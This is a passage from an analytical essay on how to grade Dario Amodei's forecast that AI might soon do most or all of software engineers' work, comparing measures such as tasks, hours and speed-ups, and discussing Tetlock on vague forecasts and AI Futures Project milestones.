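If it completes only 30% of the ten-hour tasks, its share of the hours falls to 49%, which is no longer "most", though its share of the tasks barely changes.

"End to end" is ambiguous too. If AI does seven of the eight lifecycle stages for every new feature, and a person always handles the release, AI does most of the stages but completes no feature by itself. Amodei's "most, maybe all" could refer to the share of stages AI does or the share of features it completes by itself.

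The hours a person would have needed to do the work are a better measure than tasks. An agent's running time can mislead, because an agent can run for hours without producing anything useful. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agents' time for every day that its people worked. Counting running time as work would put the agents' share at 76% (3.1 ÷ 4.1).

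Some people would rather weigh tasks by importance than by the hours they take. Anthropic calls setting the direction a "single-digit fraction" of the work. That may be true of the hours spent, but a bad decision about what to build can waste all the hours that follow. There is no agreed way to measure importance, so hours are the best measure available.

### How each reading stands

The grade also depends on whether the forecast is about what models *can* do or what they *are* doing, and whether it covers engineers everywhere or only those at AI companies. The table shows a grade for each combination as of 6 December 2026. Work counts as end to end even if a person sets the goal, supervises and approves the result, as long as AI does the work in between.

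| Reading | Most tasks, by number | Most of the work, by hours | All of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do it at the leading AI companies | Probably true | Open | False |
| AI is doing it at the leading AI companies | Open | Probably false in August, open for January | False |
| AI can do it everywhere | Open | Probably false | False |
| AI is doing it everywhere | Probably false | Almost certainly false | False |

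A forecast of "all" is the easiest to grade, because it is false if there is even one kind of task that AI usually can't finish. When writing serving code between August and October, OpenAI's agents finished only 25% of their tasks without help. In Anthropic's ratings for August, Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously. In November, OpenAI said that "humans are still central to AI development", which Udinmwen quotes in a headline.

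The argument that AI can do most of an engineer's tasks, counted by number, depends on the short ones. In October, OpenAI's agents finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours unaided, and shorter tasks are generally easier. If most of an engineer's tasks take less than two hours, agents can probably do more than half of them. But long tasks make up a larger share of an engineer's hours than of the task count, and agents finished only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks.

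These figures cover work that researchers chose to hand over, and may not hold for the rest of the job. METR expects time horizons for all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). A model that can manage a 12-hour coding task might therefore fail at a half-hour negotiation between two teams.

Amodei said "doing", and what models are doing depends partly on how fast companies adopt them. In *We are near the end of the exponential*, Patel dismissed slow adoption as "cope", an excuse for what models can't do. He argued that companies go to great trouble to hire people because people are useful, and that an AI that can read all of a company's documents in minutes should be easier to take on than a new employee. Amodei's opposing example was a large food company, which would start using a new tool many months after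 a startup.

Slow adoption is a reasonable explanation for the food company but a poor one for the AI companies. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that nearly everyone at OpenAI used Codex. By October the median researcher there was using $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices. When agents in such a company need help with most of their longer tasks, it is most likely because they can't yet do them alone, though companies also reserve some decisions for people.

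Outside OpenAI, Johnston and colleagues found adoption lower and more uneven, but the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold between the start and the middle of 2026. The share of individual users who gave Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold. That figure counts requests, and the agents may have failed at many of them. Professional developers told JetBrains in the summer that agents generated about 47% of their code. Agents' share of whole engineering jobs must have been much lower, since writing code is only part of the work.

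### The fairest reading

The fairest reading of this forecast is probably that AI would be doing most of the work, measured in hours, at the leading AI companies. In the World Economic Forum transcript, Amodei was talking about Anthropic's own engineers and about speeding up the development of new models, which happens inside AI companies. His remarks at the time therefore support limiting the forecast to those companies, which was not true of his March 2025 forecast.

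One way to estimate AI's share of the hours is from how much faster engineers work. If a job that used to take 100 hours now takes a person 50, AI has saved her half of the time. AI's share is more than half only if she works more than twice as fast:

*share of the hours = 1 − 1 ÷ speed-up*

In a mid-2026 update from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo estimated the speed-up for engineers at AI companies at 2 times, which would make AI's share of the work 50%, exactly the threshold. The median answer in Anthropic's staff poll was 4 times, which would make AI's share 75%, but people tend to overestimate such gains. A speed-up also doesn't show that AI did any task end to end, because it could have done half of every task.

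Anthropic's ratings come closer to measuring that. AI led about 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. If the share kept rising by the same number of percentage points each month, it would reach about 47% by 20 January, just short of "most". The use of new technology often follows an S-curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. On that path, the share would reach about 87% by the same date. The ratings also include research, where AI may be less advanced than in engineering, and they count tasks as led by AI even if a person did a small part.

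Amodei hedged his forecast with "might" and "I don't know," so a miss in January would not refute him. He was more confident that AI would be building its own successors within a few years, and found it "very hard" to see how that could take longer.

### Where the engineer's job ends

How much of a software engineer's job AI does also depends on what the job includes. In February 2026, Patel counted vision memos as part of an engineer's work, while Amodei considered them the company's work. Patel argued that AI might master all the work whose results a computer can check and still not automate software engineering.

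In a 40-hour week, an engineer might spend 30 hours on design, code and tests, and 10 on writing memos and deciding what customers need. AI that took over 18 of the 30 hours and none of the 10 would do 60% of the job if the job is only those 30 hours, as Amodei might define it, and 45% if it is all 40, as Patel might define it.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' independent description of software developers' work includes working out what users need, but not writing about the company's vision. That supports Amodei on the memos, but it also supports Patel's broader point, because a computer can't easily check whether an engineer has understood the users.

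A fair test would also take its list of tasks from the job as it was when Amodei spoke. Since January 2026, many engineers have spent more of their time supervising agents. If supervising AI counts as engineering, AI can never do "all" of the work while anyone supervises it.

### How both sides move the test

Supporters of a forecast can rescue it by narrowing it, as Amodei did when he changed "the code" to code on "many teams" at Anthropic. Supporters of the Davos forecast could also narrow the job, by assigning whatever AI still does badly to the company, the product manager or the customer, until "what software engineers do" means whatever AI can do.

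Sceptics can move the test the other way, from code to engineering and then to jobs. When AI writes nearly all the code, they can point out that people still design and review it. If AI took over that work too, they could point out that companies still employ engineers. Parnas noticed a similar habit in how people used the phrase "automatic programming".

Journalists changed what the forecast claimed within days of the Davos session. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei said software engineers were six to 12 months from being "obsolete". *'We're 6-12 Months Away From AI Doing Everything Software Engineers Do'* (Rahul M, 2026) replaced "most, maybe all" with "everything" in its headline, although the article quoted the full sentence. *Anthropic’s head of Claude Code on how the tool won over non-coders* (Nolan, 2026) kept "most, maybe all" but left out "I think, I don't know". Anyone who graded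 the forecast from the Fortune version in January would probably mark Amodei wrong for a claim he didn't make.

Changing the test is fair when it returns to what the forecaster originally said, as Amodei did when he objected that he had never forecast 90% fewer engineers. Asking a new question openly while leaving the old grade unchanged is also fair, as Patel did when he asked about productivity instead of lines of code. It is unfair to change whose code counts after the deadline and then call the original forecast correct. One useful check is to ask whether the person would have proposed the same change if the result had gone the other way.

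In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt rightly told readers that he was grading a charitable reading of the March 2025 forecast.

### Tetlock on vague forecasts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has spent decades scoring experts' forecasts, and he found that many are too vague to score. *Superforecasting* (2015), which he wrote with Dan Gardner, recounts an example from 1951, when the American intelligence analyst Sherman Kent's office wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Kent meant odds of about 65%. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they meant by it, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

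"We might be six to 12 months away" has the same problem. Someone who takes "might" to mean a 20% chance will plan very differently from someone who takes it to mean 80%, and each can claim afterwards that Amodei agreed with them.

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock listed the defences experts used when their forecasts failed. Two common ones were that the event nearly happened and that only the timing was wrong. Amodei's supporters could use both in January. Being slightly late is a much smaller error than being wrong about the direction, but forecasters should say beforehand how much lateness they would accept.

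Tetlock wanted questions to be clear enough that a clairvoyant who could see the future, but not read the questioner's mind, could answer them. The Davos forecast fails that test because someone who knew everything engineers and models would do on 20 January would still have to ask which engineers Amodei meant and how to count their work.

A vague forecast is also more likely to come true than a specific one. Eli Lifland worked on *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's detailed scenario of AI's near future, published in April 2025. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), he says specific hypotheses are worth writing down even when each is unlikely.

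### Definitions made to be tested

The scenario's main coding milestone, the *superhuman coder*, goes far beyond the Davos forecast. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines it as an AI that by itself is as productive as an AI company would be with 30 times as many coders, all as good as its best and working 30 times as fast. For a company with 100 coders, the AI would have to match 3,000 of the best ones, each working at 30 times the normal speed.

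The group now uses a milestone that it acknowledges is easier, the *automated coder*. AI reaches it when it can do as much coding without people as people could without AI, using no more than 5% of an AI company's computing power. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also describes the milestone as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work.

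Engineers would still be useful even at this milestone. Suppose a company's engineers could finish 100 tasks a month without AI. AI reaches the milestone when it can finish as many without them. Kokotajlo estimates that AI would by then make engineers about 20 times as fast, so the two together would finish about 2,000. A 20-fold speed-up also means that AI saves 95% of the time engineers spend on each task, so the milestone requires far more than "most".

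The definition is precise but hard to test, because no company will lay off its engineers to find out. OpenAI's November survey offers some indirect evidence. According to EconoTimes, the median researcher would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the best coding agents. They would have to be willing to give up every software engineer to meet the definition. The comparison is rough, because research teams include non-engineers, and losing the last few people would probably hurt more than losing the first few.

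The date is also very uncertain. In the simplest version of the group's forecast, the speed-up minus one doubles at a fixed interval, which Kokotajlo estimates at five months. Going from a speed-up of 2 times to 20 times raises that quantity from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That would be around spring 2028. If the current speed-up were only 1.04 times, which Kokotajlo treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, reaching 20 times would take about 44 months.

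The forecasters' median dates in the spring were mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland, and their mid-year update changed them only slightly. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing a single parameter in the group's full model could move the date from 2028 to 2049. A clear definition lets people measure a forecast's error but doesn't make the forecast accurate.

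OpenAI's *automated research intern* is easier to observe but much vaguer. The company's chief executive announced in October 2025 that it aimed to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). On 6 September 2026 OpenAI declared the goal met. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

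That definition sets no minimum success rate and no limit on human help. An agent that finished one three-day task in ten, with a researcher correcting it every hour, might qualify. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and graded itself. But the goal had a clear date, and OpenAI published evidence with its verdict, which is more than most forecasters do. Because the definition includes human direction, meeting it would not fulfil the Davos forecast.

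Prediction sites such as Metaculus and Manifold address self-grading by writing each question's grading rules before people forecast. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project cited a combination of their questions that gave a 50% chance of artificial general intelligence, AI that can do almost everything, by 2030. That is much broader than software engineering, so the result can't be used to grade Amodei's forecast.

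### A forecast that could be graded

Anthropic's ratings make it possible to write a forecast close to the fairest reading:

- *Population:* Anthropic's AI research and development work, with the task categories and weights it used for its August 2026 figure.
- *Measure:* the share of that work that AI leads or does fully autonomously, on Anthropic's scale.
- *Threshold:* at least 50%.
- *Date:* January 2027.
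- *Data source:* the first figure Anthropic publishes for that month. If it publishes none by 30 June 2027, the forecast is void.
- *Probability:* 60%.

The 60% probability is based on the two projections. A steady rise would leave the share just short of half, while an S-curve would take it well past half. The remaining work is probably harder for AI than the work it already leads, which is a reason not to put the probability much higher. If the measure counted only fully autonomous work, the probability should be about 1%, because that share was zero in August.

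This forecast has two weaknesses. Claude rates its own role, and Anthropic could avoid a bad result by not publishing a figure. Counting an unpublished figure as a miss would fix the second problem, but the probability would then have to be lower. A better test would have outsiders draw a random sample of engineers' tasks, including those nobody gave to AI, and estimate how many hours each would have taken a person. That would cost more and require access to private records.

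### Does strict grading discourage forecasts?

Greenblatt worried that his own post would discourage people from making specific predictions. A chief executive who names a percentage and a date risks headlines if he is wrong, and he can avoid that risk by saying only that AI will "transform" work. Strict grading could therefore discourage the most informative forecasts. Greenblatt's answer was to praise executives who make meaningful short-term forecasts and admit when those forecasts fail. He wanted Anthropic to forecast what would happen in the next 3 to 12 months, such as which engineering tasks AI would do autonomously.

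Praise would help, but grading can also be fairer. Critics can refuse to give a vague forecast credit when it seems to come true, so that vagueness has a downside too. Forecasters can give probabilities, which make a single miss much less damaging, because someone who gives events a 60% chance should expect four in ten of them not to happen.

There is some evidence that people will forecast under strict rules. From 2011 to 2015, thousands of volunteers forecast the answers to about 500 precisely worded questions in a tournament run by American intelligence agencies, in which Tetlock's team competed. The AI Futures Project also publicly grades its own scenario, *AI 2027*. In mid-2026 it estimated that AI was progressing 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. It went on publishing forecasts after admitting that China had not concentrated its AI projects as the scenario described, and that its biggest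 error was about how much attention the public would pay to AI.

Those people had less to lose than Amodei, because customers and investors act on what a chief executive says. Some executives would probably stop naming dates if critics graded every remark strictly. That would be a loss to the public, because even Amodei's vague statement at Davos showed how fast the head of a leading AI company expected engineering to change. But Amodei could keep speaking loosely at conferences if Anthropic also published a few forecasts each year with numbers, dates and rules for grading them.
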